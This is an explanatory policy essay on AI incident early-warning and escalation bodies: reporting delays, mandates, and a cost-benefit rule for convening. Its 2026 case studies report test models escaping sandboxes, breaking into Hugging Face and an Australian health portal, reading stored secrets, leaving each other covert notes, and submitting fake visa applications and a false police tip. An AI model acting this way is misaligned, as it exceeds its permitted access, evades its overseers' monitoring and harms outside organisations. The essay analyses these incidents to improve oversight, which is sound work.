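# Early-warning and escalation bodies for AI incidents, and when they should convene

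## What is an early-warning and escalation body for AI incidents?

An early-warning and escalation body for AI incidents is a standing group that receives signs of serious harm from an artificial intelligence (AI) system, judges how grave they are, and refers them to people with the authority to act. Its members, mandate and procedure are in place before an incident occurs. Governments already run similar arrangements for epidemics, nuclear accidents, cyberattacks and humanitarian disasters.

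The arrangements for AI are newer and not yet connected. The European Union and California require some developers to report certain incidents, but *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) found no working criteria for deciding when an incident should go beyond one country's authorities. Similarly, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear threshold for starting an emergency response to loss of control, in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous system.

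### The basic terms

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm. According to the OECD's *Name it to tame it*, the harm may be direct or indirect, and it may affect people's health, critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. The OECD uses the term "AI hazard" for cases where an AI system could cause such harm but has not done so.

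A near miss is an event that caused no serious harm but could easily have done so. An aviation "incident" is close to what most AI policy documents would call a near miss. In an example from the AI Incident Database's *Defining an “AI Incident”*, a small cockpit fire that the crew quickly puts out is an "incident", but the same fire is an "accident" if it burns someone.

An early-warning sign is an observation that makes serious harm seem more likely before that harm has occurred or before anyone has confirmed it. It need not involve an event. For example, a laboratory test showing that a model can find and exploit unknown software flaws is a sign, even if nobody has used the model that way. Near misses are often signs too, since the same fault may recur and cause harm the next time.

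A trigger is a condition, set in advance, that obliges someone to report, escalate or convene when it is met. Under EU rules for financial firms, for example, a computer failure in a critical service can count as "major" when it passes thresholds such as 100,000 affected clients or 24 hours' duration. A duty officer can check those numbers at any hour. By contrast, one of the tests in the EU's AI Act is whether an event infringed legal obligations that protect fundamental rights, and Gomez and colleagues warn that such tests are hard to apply under time pressure.

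Escalation means passing a matter to a level with more authority or a wider reach. Convening means bringing a body's members together to assess a specific warning sign or incident and decide what to do. A matter can go up several levels without a body convening, and much of the difficulty arises between these two steps.

### Proven damage or possible damage

Existing definitions of an AI incident differ on whether harm must already have happened. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, which records a closed meeting of 36 experts in London in December 2025, calls the two kinds damage-centred and concern-centred. Damage-centred definitions cover only tangible, proven harm, while concern-centred ones also include near misses and hazards.

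The AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" is damage-centred. It requires a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, an infringement of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. The AI Incident Database, a public archive, accepts alleged harms and near harms. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, is mostly damage-centred. Three of its four kinds of "critical safety incident" require actual harm, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026). The fourth, which requires no actual harm, is a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. US federal guidance of October 2026 also uses a definition based on conduct rather than damage.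 It defines a "control incident" as a significant uninstructed action by an AI agent that breaks its operator's limits, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*.

The definitions probably differ in large part because they serve different purposes. A statute attaches duties, deadlines and liability to its definition, so a company must be able to tell whether it has met the condition, and a court must be able to check afterwards. Deaths and power cuts meet both needs. An archive meant to help people learn loses little by including an unproved case, and doing so may reveal a pattern early. The experts in London worried that narrow definitions miss early signals and that broad ones overwhelm recipients with noise. Broad definitions also produce more false alarms, meaning warnings or meetings over signs that would never have led to serious harm.

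The theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, shows most clearly why waiting for damage is a problem. Whoever holds the weights can run the model without its maker's safeguards. Under SB 53, the theft becomes a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. But the developer who notices the theft would have difficulty learning of the injury, which may happen months later, in another country, and be caused by someone the developer has never heard of. Gomez and colleagues count this among the main ways a reporting regime can miss the incidents it was built to catch. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires faster reporting here, with a five-day deadline for serious security breaches, including the theft of weights. But it allows slower reporting of near misses, which the EU's AI Office may learn about only in a four-weekly update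 on an unresolved serious incident, or in a final report up to 60 days after the incident ends.

### From first sign to action

Seven steps lead from the first sign of a problem to a response, with time passing between each step and the next. The sign appears, a person or a monitoring program detects it, the finder reports it, the recipient assesses the report, a body convenes, the body decides what to do, and someone carries out the decision.

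The table names each delay and gives its length in hours for an invented case. At hour 0, a company's AI agent (a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks by itself) opens an account at an outside hosting firm and starts running unauthorised copies of itself there. At hour 100, one copy disables a hospital's booking system. The company reviews its agents' logs once a week, and an engineer spots the account at hour 120.

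| Gap | Delay | Hours (invented) | Clock at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sign to detection | Detection delay | 120 | 120 |
| Detection to report | Reporting delay | 24 | 144 |
| Report to assessment | Assessment delay | 6 | 150 |
| Assessment to convening | Convening delay | 4 | 154 |
| Convening to decision | Decision delay | 2 | 156 |
| Decision to action | Action delay | 4 | 160 |

The committee in this story is already fast. If it had met the instant the assessment was ready, the hosting firm would have shut the copies down at hour 156 instead of hour 160, still more than two days after the hospital lost its bookings. If the company had instead read its logs every day, it would have detected the problem by hour 24. With every other delay unchanged, the hosting firm would then have shut the copies down by hour 64, a day and a half before the hospital had any trouble.

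A response prevents serious harm only if D + R < H, where D is the detection delay, R is the sum of the five delays after it, and H is the time from the first sign to serious harm. Since R cannot be negative, once D is larger than H, no improvement in reporting, meeting or deciding can prevent that harm. A quick meeting may still limit what follows, which can matter a great deal.

D is also the delay that a committee can control least. Sidhu and colleagues describe several layers of automated monitoring that developers run: filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs as they occur, slower checks on whatever the filters flag, and periodic reviews of stored logs for failures that the real-time layer cannot recognise. A sign that only the log reviews can catch goes unnoticed until the next review, and some signs escape all three layers. They cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services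 in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Participants at the London meeting thought that AI incidents come to light mainly through journalism, social media and lawsuits, none of which is quick. Statutory deadlines do little to shorten D, because a deadline such as California's starts at discovery.

H may be short. Participants at a US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) workshop warned that agent failures may unfold faster than human responders can react, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Somani and colleagues add that containment may not work if a system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk.

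Once someone has noticed an incident, the law often gives companies days to report it. The AI Act gives providers 2 days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious incidents. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A company that used the full 15 days would add 360 hours to the chain, more than twice the length of the invented case.

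Assessment takes time because most alerts are not emergencies and someone has to sort them. No single organisation sees all the evidence, which may be split among the developer, the cloud provider and a firm that built a product on the model. AI incidents also have no standard severity classification, so two recipients can rank the same report differently.

An escalation body needs to meet mainly because different institutions usually hold the knowledge and the authority, so one official can't simply read the report and give an order. National AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, have much of the technical expertise but few powers to compel anyone. Regulators can compel companies but often lack that expertise. A meeting brings them together, but it can also stall. The London participants observed that many response plans have never been tested, and that doubt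 about who is in charge wastes time in a crisis. The last delay, between decision and action, can grow long when the company that must act is in another country and the deciding authority has no legal power over it.

Some cases skip most of the chain. For example, a developer that can switch off its own agent when it detects a problem does not need to wait for a committee.

### Four kinds of body

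People use the same few phrases ("incident body", "warning centre", "hotline") for institutions that do quite different jobs.

A reporting desk receives notices, sorts them and passes on the important ones. California's Office of Emergency Services does this under SB 53, and the EU's AI Office receives serious-incident reports from developers of the most capable general-purpose models. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes such formal notification from information sharing, the continuous exchange of safety knowledge among companies, researchers and governments. Shaffer Shane, in *AI incident reporting*, argues that the UK needs a reporting system to monitor how AI causes safety risks in practice, coordinate the response to major incidents, and spot early warnings of larger harms.

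*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) proposes a desk that would act even earlier, when someone discovers a dangerous capability rather than after an incident. "Finders", such as developers or independent researchers, would report that a model can do something dangerous, for instance make it much easier for a novice to design a biological weapon. The desk, a government "coordinator", would pass the noteworthy reports to "defenders", the agencies able to prepare countermeasures. The aim is to give defenders as much time as possible. The design borrows from cybersecurity, where researchers disclose a software flaw privately so that someone can fix it before the public learns of it. The desk's staff would read, sort and forward reports but not convene a meeting, so a report could go no further if none of its recipients had a duty to meet.

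A communication channel between governments lets one warn another. The United States and China agreed to set one up for AI incidents after their summit in late September 2026. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that each government would first need a domestic system requiring its own companies to report, and that the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. Delays in either country's reporting system would therefore delay warnings sent through the channel. The channel does not convene anyone, though a message sent through it may lead each government to call its own people together.

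Review boards convene after an incident. The best-known model is in civil aviation, where international rules direct investigators to establish what happened so that it does not happen again, and to keep that work separate from questions of blame and liability. Such a board can take months and still do its job. It contributes to early warning indirectly, because others can use its findings from one accident to decide which signs to look for next time.

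The remaining kind is a committee that can order or recommend action while events are still under way. The Inter-Agency Standing Committee, for example, coordinates international humanitarian agencies. It weighs a disaster's scale, urgency and complexity, the capacity to respond and the risk of failure, and then decides whether to commit the agencies to a surge of faster funding, senior staff and central coordination. Other committees can only advise, and their influence depends on whether those with formal power listen. Of the four kinds, only this kind is meant to convene in time to change the outcome, so questions about who may call a meeting, and on what evidence, mostly concern committees.

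One institution can do several of these jobs. A regulator, for example, may run a reporting desk and chair a crisis committee, but a report can still take days to get from the desk to the committee.

### Preventive and reactive mandates

A mandate is the authority that a body's founding document gives it. A preventive mandate allows members to meet and act on a risk before harm occurs, while a reactive mandate allows this only after harm, or an incident of a defined severity, has occurred. Gomez and colleagues classify the crisis mechanism in the EU's Digital Services Act as reactive, because the European Commission can use it to demand measures from very large online platforms only after a serious threat to public security or health has arisen.

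A couple of words can determine whether a mandate is reactive or preventive. The EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, requires firms in covered sectors to report an incident that has caused severe disruption or could cause it. Without "could cause", the duty would be reactive. The kind of mandate doesn't determine how fast a body works. A reactive committee may meet within an hour of its condition being met, sooner than a preventive one that takes weeks to agree on a date.

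A body's mandate can also fail to match the reports it receives. If a committee may meet over a risk alone, but all its reports come from a desk that accepts only cases of proven harm, its members will learn of problems no earlier than a reactive committee would. Conversely, a desk may collect near misses and forward them to a committee that has no authority to discuss them until someone gets hurt.

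## How long did recent AI incidents take to reach people who could act?

In two of the best-documented incidents of 2026, the developer first contacted the affected organisation about twelve weeks after the AI system acted. In a third, the victim discovered and announced the intrusion before the developer knew that its models were responsible. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, were training or testing the models involved in these three incidents internally.

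| | Intrusion into Hugging Face (OpenAI) | Australian Medicare statistics portal (OpenAI) | False tip to Philadelphia police (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model acts | 11–13 July | 18 June | 18 July |
| Developer notices | 19 July | 11 August | 28 September |
| Developer tells those affected | 20 July | 10 September | 7 October |
| A public authority learns of it | By 16 July, from Hugging Face | 10 September | 7 October |
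| The public learns of it | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI | 23 September | 9 October |
| Official response | Alabama subpoena, late August | Federal task force, 25 September | White House demand for immediate disclosure, October |
| Days before the developer noticed | 8 | 54 | 72 |
| Further days before it told those affected | 1 | 30 | 9 |

In each case, the developer took longer to notice the incident than to report it. Reporting deadlines that start at discovery would not have shortened the 54-day or 72-day delays in noticing.

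### The intrusion into Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a US company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws, with some safeguards switched off to measure what the models could do without them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the models escaped their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face while looking for answers to their test questions. They ran their own code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

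Hugging Face caught the intruder within days. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that the company had removed the attacker and gone to the police. It described the attacker as an autonomous AI agent system, but Hugging Face did not know which model was behind it or who was running it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the day after the disclosure, as a customer worried about its own data.

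OpenAI received its first useful alert, about odd activity inside its own network, on 19 July at 12:03 UTC. Responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, the agents read 956 stored secrets and took control of a machine underneath their test environment, according to the timeline in OpenAI's technical report. On 20 July the two companies compared their investigations and found the same stolen credentials in both.

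The eight days in the table run from the break-in to that alert, but people at OpenAI had seen signs of trouble much earlier. In May, agents that were meant to work separately started leaving each other notes on a shared internal server. In late May, an internal team saw some of this activity and also saw that the agents had internet access they should not have had. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. The responders traced it to the same cybersecurity test and to the notes on the server, and the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had knocked the server offline, OpenAI opened a security incident. It fixed the weaknesses it had found and restarted the tests on 7 July, and four days later the agents were inside Hugging Face.

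The company had about six weeks between the first sighting and the break-in. Some employees had noticed the message board, but the leaders handling the July incident did not know about it or understand why it mattered. In the inequality D + R < H, D was close to zero and H was more than 40 days. The company still ran out of time because nobody finished the assessment, not because it failed to tell outsiders.

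An earlier meeting had a better chance of preventing the harm in this case than in the others. If the team from May, the responders from June and someone with the power to keep the tests switched off had met on 5 July, they would have known most of the relevant facts between them. OpenAI concedes that some early signals should have led to an earlier response. But a meeting alone might not have been enough. The responders on 27 June knew about the message board and saw no need to stop, so the people at a July meeting would also have needed a rule, or a more cautious habit, of halting when agents communicated without permission. Nobody outside OpenAI could have called such a meeting, because nobody outside the company knew what was happening.

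There was a smaller opportunity to intervene between 16 and 19 July. Hugging Face had told the police and published what it knew, and it had noticed that the attacking system seemed to be built on a tool for security research. Few companies run security tests at that scale. If a government body had received the report and asked each of them to check its logs, OpenAI might have found the connection before the agents broke further into its own systems on 19 July, though too late to help Hugging Face.

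Better monitoring might also have made a meeting unnecessary. OpenAI now has automated monitors that read its models' chains of thought, the text a model produces while working through a problem. These monitors were not running on the tests involved in the incident. The company estimates that its current system would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be generous, since OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at catching this kind of behaviour.

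### The Australian health portal

About three weeks before the Hugging Face intrusion, another experimental OpenAI model got into an Australian government system without anyone knowing. The model was researching public spending on medicines and was supposed to use published statistics. Instead, it gained non-public access to the statistics service of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reproduces the company's statement that the model ran commands, retrieved internal files and credentials, and wrote files of its own. The model did not reach individual patients' records.

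The access took place on 18 June, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) has 18 July, probably a slip, as OpenAI also places the events in June. The government's systems did not detect the access. OpenAI found it only because the Hugging Face incident in July had prompted a review of older training and testing records.

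OpenAI then took another 30 days to tell anyone in Australia. Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェント、オーストラリア政府の医療統計ポータルに不正アクセス* (2026) dates the discovery to 11 August. It adds that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not raise the matter when he met Australia's deputy prime minister on 1 September. OpenAI emailed the notice on 10 September to a public mailbox that researchers use to report security flaws, so it took longer to reach ministers.

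Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, said officials were still not confident they knew what the agent had been doing until a technical briefing with OpenAI on 22 September, KBIA reported. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public the next day in New York. The briefing came 96 days after the model's action. OpenAI took 54 days to notice the action and another 30 to write to the government, and the briefing took place 12 days after that.

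A meeting in August or September could have limited the exposure, but it could not have prevented the intrusion, which was long over. OpenAI's notice included the weakness the agent had found, and the government has since closed the portal and moved the data to more secure systems. Until the government knew of the weakness, someone with worse intentions could have used it to get in. An August warning would have let the government start closing off that route up to a month earlier.

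Detection in June would have been more useful because it would have given OpenAI a confirmed case of a model breaking into an outside organisation, 23 days before the agents entered Hugging Face. The on-call staff who let the test continue on 27 June might have judged the alert differently if they had known that another model had got into a government system nine days earlier.

### Anthropic's visa applications and police tip

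Two incidents at Anthropic did much less damage but still took months to become public. In one, a model under test was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US visa application. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete applications, some in May and some in August, according to Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026). The department processed none of them and said that the model had not compromised its systems. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government and made it public in October, at least four months after the first application.

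Hoefer doesn't say when Anthropic discovered the applications, so it's unclear how much of the delay came from not noticing them and how much from not telling anyone. The filing dates alone suggest that nobody at Anthropic understood the problem in May, or at least that nobody fixed it, because the same thing happened again in August. By then the company had extra reason to look. In July it had announced three cases in which Claude got out of a test environment and gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, according to PhillyVoice's *Anthropic AI model submitted false tip about a homicide case* (2026).

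An earlier meeting would probably have changed little here, because a committee of outside officials would have had almost nothing to decide. An engineer who spotted the first stray form in May could have stopped the test without consulting anyone, which would have prevented the August applications.

The other incident began on 18 July, when a model being tested on randomly chosen websites reached a Philadelphia police page for tips about unsolved murders. It submitted a made-up tip, posing as someone who might know about the case. Anthropic found this on 28 September, told the police on 7 October and met them the next day, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). PhillyVoice dates the tip to 28 July, which would shorten the undetected period from 72 days to 62.

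The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip unacceptable. Nearly all of that time passed before Anthropic detected the tip. Anthropic made contact nine days after it found out, compared with thirty days for OpenAI in the Australian case. Anthropic made the incident public two days later, in a report on several kinds of unintended behaviour found in an internal review. The White House's new AI task force responded by telling developers that immediate notification was not optional.

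A meeting would not have changed the outcome in Philadelphia, because the tip landed in a spam folder and never reached the centre that vets tips. Even if it had, a person would have had to review it before investigators followed it up, according to a police spokesman quoted by PhillyVoice. The incident was a fairly distant near miss, but it mattered as a warning because it was part of a pattern. By late July, models from two companies had sent false information to organisations unconnected with their tests, or broken into them, without being instructed to. Each company knew about only some of its own cases, and no outside body could put them together.

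### The Grok deepfakes

The problem was easy to detect in the case of Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI operates on the social network X. From late December 2025, users publicly asked Grok to undress women, and in some cases children, in photographs, and it posted the results as public replies. The researcher Genevieve Oh counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour over one day in early January 2026, Bloomberg reported.

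Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January. X restricted image generation to paying subscribers on 9 January, and Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January. On 14 January, X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. The European Commission opened formal proceedings on 26 January, after X had made its main changes.

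Nobody had to discover this incident or confess to it. The time went on assessing what was happening, deciding what to do and getting X to do it. An earlier meeting could have made a large difference, because the harm was still growing. At Oh's rate, Grok produced about 160,000 such images a day, so a decision even one day sooner would have spared many people. (The rate surely varied, and it would be wrong to multiply it across the whole period.)

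But the meeting would have needed to include someone who could make X act, or at least persuade it to. An expert committee that met on 1 January and issued a statement of concern would have told the regulators little they couldn't already see on the site. The regulators lacked a quick way to require a temporary halt while the slower legal process ran.

### How typical these delays are

Manifold Security, a company that sells security for AI systems, keeps a ledger of publicly reported incidents in which AI agents took harmful actions that their operators did not intend. By 30 October 2026 it contained 59 incidents from July 2025 to September 2026. The median time from an agent's first action to disclosure was 70 days, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*

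The figure is useful but rough. Manifold has a commercial interest in the problem looking serious, but its method may understate the delays because its ledger includes only incidents that have been made public. It omits cases that companies haven't disclosed or haven't found, and some of those will have run for far longer than 70 days.

The start date is also a matter of judgement. OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face intrusion 10 days after the agents first got into Hugging Face's servers. The delay was 70 days if counted from 12 May, when an agent first left a note for others.

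The ledger measures disclosure to the public, and a government may learn of an incident much earlier or later. Australian officials had an email 13 days before the public heard anything. Philadelphia police had two days' notice. In another OpenAI case, in which the company's agents took over a German wiki, the European Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report but would not say when (Fortune, 2026). Because the AI Act's deadlines count in days, outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI had met them.

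Company disclosures also often lack detail. Only 24% of the incidents in the ledger came with a full account of the root cause, and only 12% with the exact model and version. Without these details, another developer will struggle to work out whether its own systems have the same fault.

### Why companies wait to tell

Liability is the most obvious reason. Hoefer points out that plaintiffs, regulators and prosecutors can use a candid report, which sets out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew at the time. The Australian inquiry is looking at whether OpenAI could face criminal charges. In 2026, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident, and other states' attorneys general asked it to preserve documents, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Two members of Congress asked OpenAI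 whether it knew of similar cases. After the German wiki case came out, one of them said publicly that OpenAI had declined to answer.

Fear of backlash also keeps some breaches from being reported. HiddenLayer (2026), another AI security vendor, surveyed 250 IT and security leaders, and 53% admitted that they had withheld a breach report for this reason, while 85% supported mandatory disclosure. These answers are compatible, though HiddenLayer regards them as hypocrisy. A company that discloses alone looks worse than its silent competitors, and a rule that binds everyone removes that disadvantage. The respondents worked in organisations that use AI, so the figures may not carry over to the few companies that build the most advanced models.

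Companies sometimes cite antitrust law. Competitors may worry that a regulator will treat it as collusion if they exchange details of unreleased models or agree to stop a certain kind of test. This worry is relevant to a system in which developers warn each other, but it does not explain why, in the Australian case, it took 30 days to tell the government that a model had been inside its computers.

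The remaining reason, an unfinished investigation, is the most defensible. In August OpenAI was working through months of old records and had found activity at four Australian agencies, but the cases differed greatly. The model had broken into Services Australia, which runs the Medicare portal. At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, its attempts to get past access controls had failed, and the material it downloaded appears to have been public already. If OpenAI had sent all four agencies the same alarming message on the first day, at least one would have spent time on a compromise that never happened. An early public statement can also point attackers to a weakness before anyone has fixed it. Hal Lonas, chief technology officer of the identity-verification company Trulioo, told IT Brew that the choice was a balance between being responsible and being prepared, though he also thought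 70 days was far too long.

These are good reasons to delay publication, but much weaker reasons not to tell the affected organisation. The sender of a private message can say that the facts are incomplete. Jack Nelson, the security chief at the software company Ivanti, suggested that companies may often need to contact users before they tell the public. Hugging Face went further and published a notice while it still didn't know who had attacked it. It advised users to replace their access credentials, which they could do without knowing who the attacker was, and four days later OpenAI could compare its own findings with the notice.

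OpenAI's conduct also suggests that the investigation was not the main cause of the Australian delay, because it alerted two companies while its inquiries were far from complete. On 6 July, a day after opening its security incident, it reported a flaw to the maker of the server software that its agents had exploited. It contacted Hugging Face on the same day that it found the link between their two investigations. Software companies have long had routines for reporting flaws to each other, and Hugging Face was already looking for the culprit and could answer at once. No such routine existed for telling a foreign government that a model had entered its systems, and the message went to a general mailbox.

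Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary hearing on 6 October that the company had learned it was better to inform people even with partial information, The Straits Times reported. He said OpenAI would now notify those affected immediately and send regular updates. The updates matter as much as the speed of the first notice, since the Australian government took 12 days after it was notified to be confident that it understood what had happened.

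## Should a body wait for proof of harm before it meets?

A body should usually meet before harm is proven, as long as the first meeting requires few resources and commits nobody to drastic action. Waiting for proof avoids meetings over false alarms, but it uses up time in which a response could still prevent the harm.

### The disagreement in London

Experts at the Athens Roundtable, held in London in December 2025, disagreed about how far to act ahead of harm, according to The Future Society. Some wanted requirements in place before anything went wrong. They argued that AI systems could cause large-scale harm quickly and that some harms cannot be undone, so anyone deploying a system should identify plausible incidents and plan for them in advance. Others wanted to build capacity step by step, using evidence from actual incidents. They thought precautionary requirements were burdensome and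 speculative, and they expected opponents to attack them as overreach, which would make them hard to sustain.

The complaint that preventive measures are burdensome was mostly about duties on companies. A rule that makes every deployer write response plans costs many firms money each year, whether or not anything happens. A meeting takes some officials an afternoon. The complaint is therefore much weaker against a body's mandate to meet before harm is proven than against a preventive duty on industry. It becomes stronger if the body can order something expensive at that meeting, such as suspending a model that turns out to be harmless.

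The reactive side has a good reply to the point about irreversible harm. Planners can know that some harms are irreversible without knowing which ones to prepare for. They can imagine hundreds of AI disasters but have evidence about only a few, so they may well prepare for the wrong ones. Real incidents show how systems fail. OpenAI's staff learned from one that agents in separate tests would leave each other notes on a shared server. Plans made too early also become outdated, since advances in capability can make response procedures obsolete, as the London participants noted. A body that keeps meeting about imagined dangers might also lose its funding before a real one arrives.

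Advocates of precaution can answer that learning from incidents works only if the first one is survivable and someone hears about it in time. The incidents of 2026 suggest that anyone who waits for evidence from an incident will get it late and incomplete. "Speculative" is a fair criticism of a forecast about AI in general, but less so of an alert about a particular system, which may report a fault that already exists. In May, for example, an OpenAI team saw that test agents had internet access they should not have had.

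The Future Society recommends a compromise in which companies must immediately report severe incidents that have already happened, but can report near misses and early-warning signs voluntarily. This limits the reporting burden, but it lets companies decide whether to submit the reports that a preventive body needs most.

### A reactive body: the Cyber Safety Review Board

The US Cyber Safety Review Board shows how a reactive mandate works. President Biden ordered its creation in May 2021 in response to the SolarWinds breach, as Herr (2024) told a Senate committee. The attackers had hidden malicious code in a software company's updates and used it to enter government and corporate networks. The accompanying White House fact sheet, *President Signs Executive Order Charting New Course to Improve the Nation's Cybersecurity* (2021), described a board that might convene after a significant cyber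 incident, analyse what had happened and recommend improvements.

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) chartered the board in September 2021 and announced it the following February. DHS's *Notice of the Establishment of the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2022) listed three ways the board could be convened. It would meet after any incident serious enough for the government to set up a Cyber Unified Coordination Group, which coordinates the response across agencies. The president, through the national security adviser, could also direct it to meet. The homeland security secretary or the director of CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, could convene it whenever they thought it necessary.

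Even the last route, which does not mention harm, required an incident, because CISA's *CSRB Charter* (2023) tied the board's reviews to "significant cyber incidents". The board's members, who came from government and industry, could not start a review themselves. CISA's *CSRB FAQs* (2024) reserved that power for the president, the secretary and the agency's director. A member who noticed a worrying pattern would have had to persuade one of those three people to start a review.

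The board never reviewed SolarWinds, the breach that had led to its creation. DFRLab's *Future-Proofing the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024) called that choice controversial and argued for public criteria for selecting cases and a power to subpoena companies that refused to cooperate. In a later Lawfare article, a writer who had apparently helped to set up the board conceded that its founders should have given it much clearer standards. Even after an actual incident, someone still had to decide whether it deserved a review, so the incident alone did not give the board the unambiguous reason to meet that the reactive side in London might assume.

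The board's end also bears on the argument about political support. On 20 January 2025 the acting homeland security secretary, Benjamine Huffman, issued a memo ending all memberships of the department's advisory committees, including the board's. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the board was then investigating how a group that US officials link to China had hacked nine American telecommunications firms. Because the memo applied to every advisory committee in the department, it is weak evidence of what anyone thought of this particular board. But the board's reactive mandate and purely advisory role did not protect it. A board created by statute would probably have been harder to remove.

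A reactive board's findings can still help with early warning. The next on-call team could learn from a review of the Hugging Face intrusion, for example, that unexpected messages between separate agents are a reason to stop a test. Lawfare's article suggests giving the board's staff steady work between incidents, as the US accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board, does. Its staff analyse trends and check whether anyone has carried out earlier recommendations. Staff at an AI board could likewise collect reports of near misses from several developers and look for patterns that no single company can see.

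### When a meeting is worth its cost

Meeting over a sign is worthwhile when

p × e × L > c

where p is the probability that the sign is real, L is the loss if the harm runs its course, e is the share of that loss that early action would avert, and c is the cost of meeting. Dividing both sides by e × L gives the break-even probability, c / (e × L). If the sign is more likely than that to be real, the body should meet.

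Suppose an incident would cause $10 million of damage, prompt action would avert 80% of it, and a half-day meeting of officials and outside experts costs $20,000. The meeting breaks even if the warning sign has a 0.25% chance of being real (20,000 / 8,000,000), so meeting would be justified well before there is proof of harm.

The share e falls as time passes. If it halves every day, the break-even probability doubles every day:

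| Days before the meeting | Share of loss averted (e) | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 0.25% |
| 1 | 40% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 20% | 1% |
| 3 | 10% | 2% |

How fast e falls depends on the kind of harm. Grok's deepfakes accumulated over days, so each day of delay lost roughly that day's share of the benefit. With a break-in, e falls more abruptly. Stopping OpenAI's tests before 11 July would have prevented the whole intrusion into Hugging Face, but stopping them later could only have limited the damage.

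The formula compares meeting now with never meeting. Someone who wants proof first is proposing something else, which is to meet later if the sign turns out to be real. Suppose that one day's wait would settle the question for certain. If the sign is real, meeting at once averts an extra 40% of the loss, or $4 million. If it is false, meeting at once wastes $20,000. Meeting immediately is therefore better when

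p × $4,000,000 > (1 − p) × $20,000

which is true for any p above about 0.5%. Between 0.25% and 0.5%, the body does better to wait a day. At 2%, the expected gain from meeting at once is $80,000 and the expected waste is $19,600, so waiting would be a mistake even though the sign is 98% likely to be false.

If a body waits, new evidence may strengthen the case for harm or may clear the system. On average, p tomorrow is the same as p today, so the prospect of stronger evidence doesn't make waiting safer. Waiting can let the body skip some unnecessary meetings, but in this example those meetings do little harm.

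When harm is irreversible, there is no longer even a narrow range in which waiting is better. Suppose an intruder is copying a model's weights and will finish within the day. Nobody can recall the copies, so e will be zero by tomorrow. Certainty would come too late to help, so the body should meet whenever p is above 0.25%. L is usually larger too, because nobody can repair the damage.

When L is very large, even a tiny probability of harm can justify a meeting. If the possible loss is $1 billion, the break-even probability falls to 0.0025%, or one in 40,000. Nobody can reliably distinguish a one-in-40,000 risk from a one-in-4-million risk, so anyone who describes a large enough catastrophe can justify a meeting about almost anything. This makes the complaint about speculation a serious one. Because a body's time is limited, it should rank signs by p × e × L and start from the top, but it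 should be suspicious of any sign that ranks highly only because someone has attached an enormous loss to it.

The formula can also account for the complaint about overreach by raising c, the cost of a meeting. Suppose that one in ten meetings over a false alarm ends with the body suspending a useful service, at a cost of $1 million. That adds about $100,000 to the average cost of a meeting and raises the break-even probability from 0.25% to 1.5%. Limiting what the first meeting can order is a better remedy than delaying it, because a later meeting with the same powers would lose some of the benefit and could still lead to costly mistakes.

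### Why most alarms about rare dangers are false

To use the rule, a body needs a rough estimate of p, which people tend to overestimate after an alarm. Suppose a monitoring tool examines 100,000 cases, of which 100 are dangerous. It catches 90% of the dangerous cases and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. Because harmless cases are so much more common, the tool flags 4,995 of them and only 90 dangerous ones.

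| | Flagged by one check | Flagged by two independent checks |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous cases, out of 100 | 90 | 81 |
| Harmless cases, out of 99,900 | 4,995 | 250 |
| Share of flagged cases that are dangerous | 1.8% | 24% |
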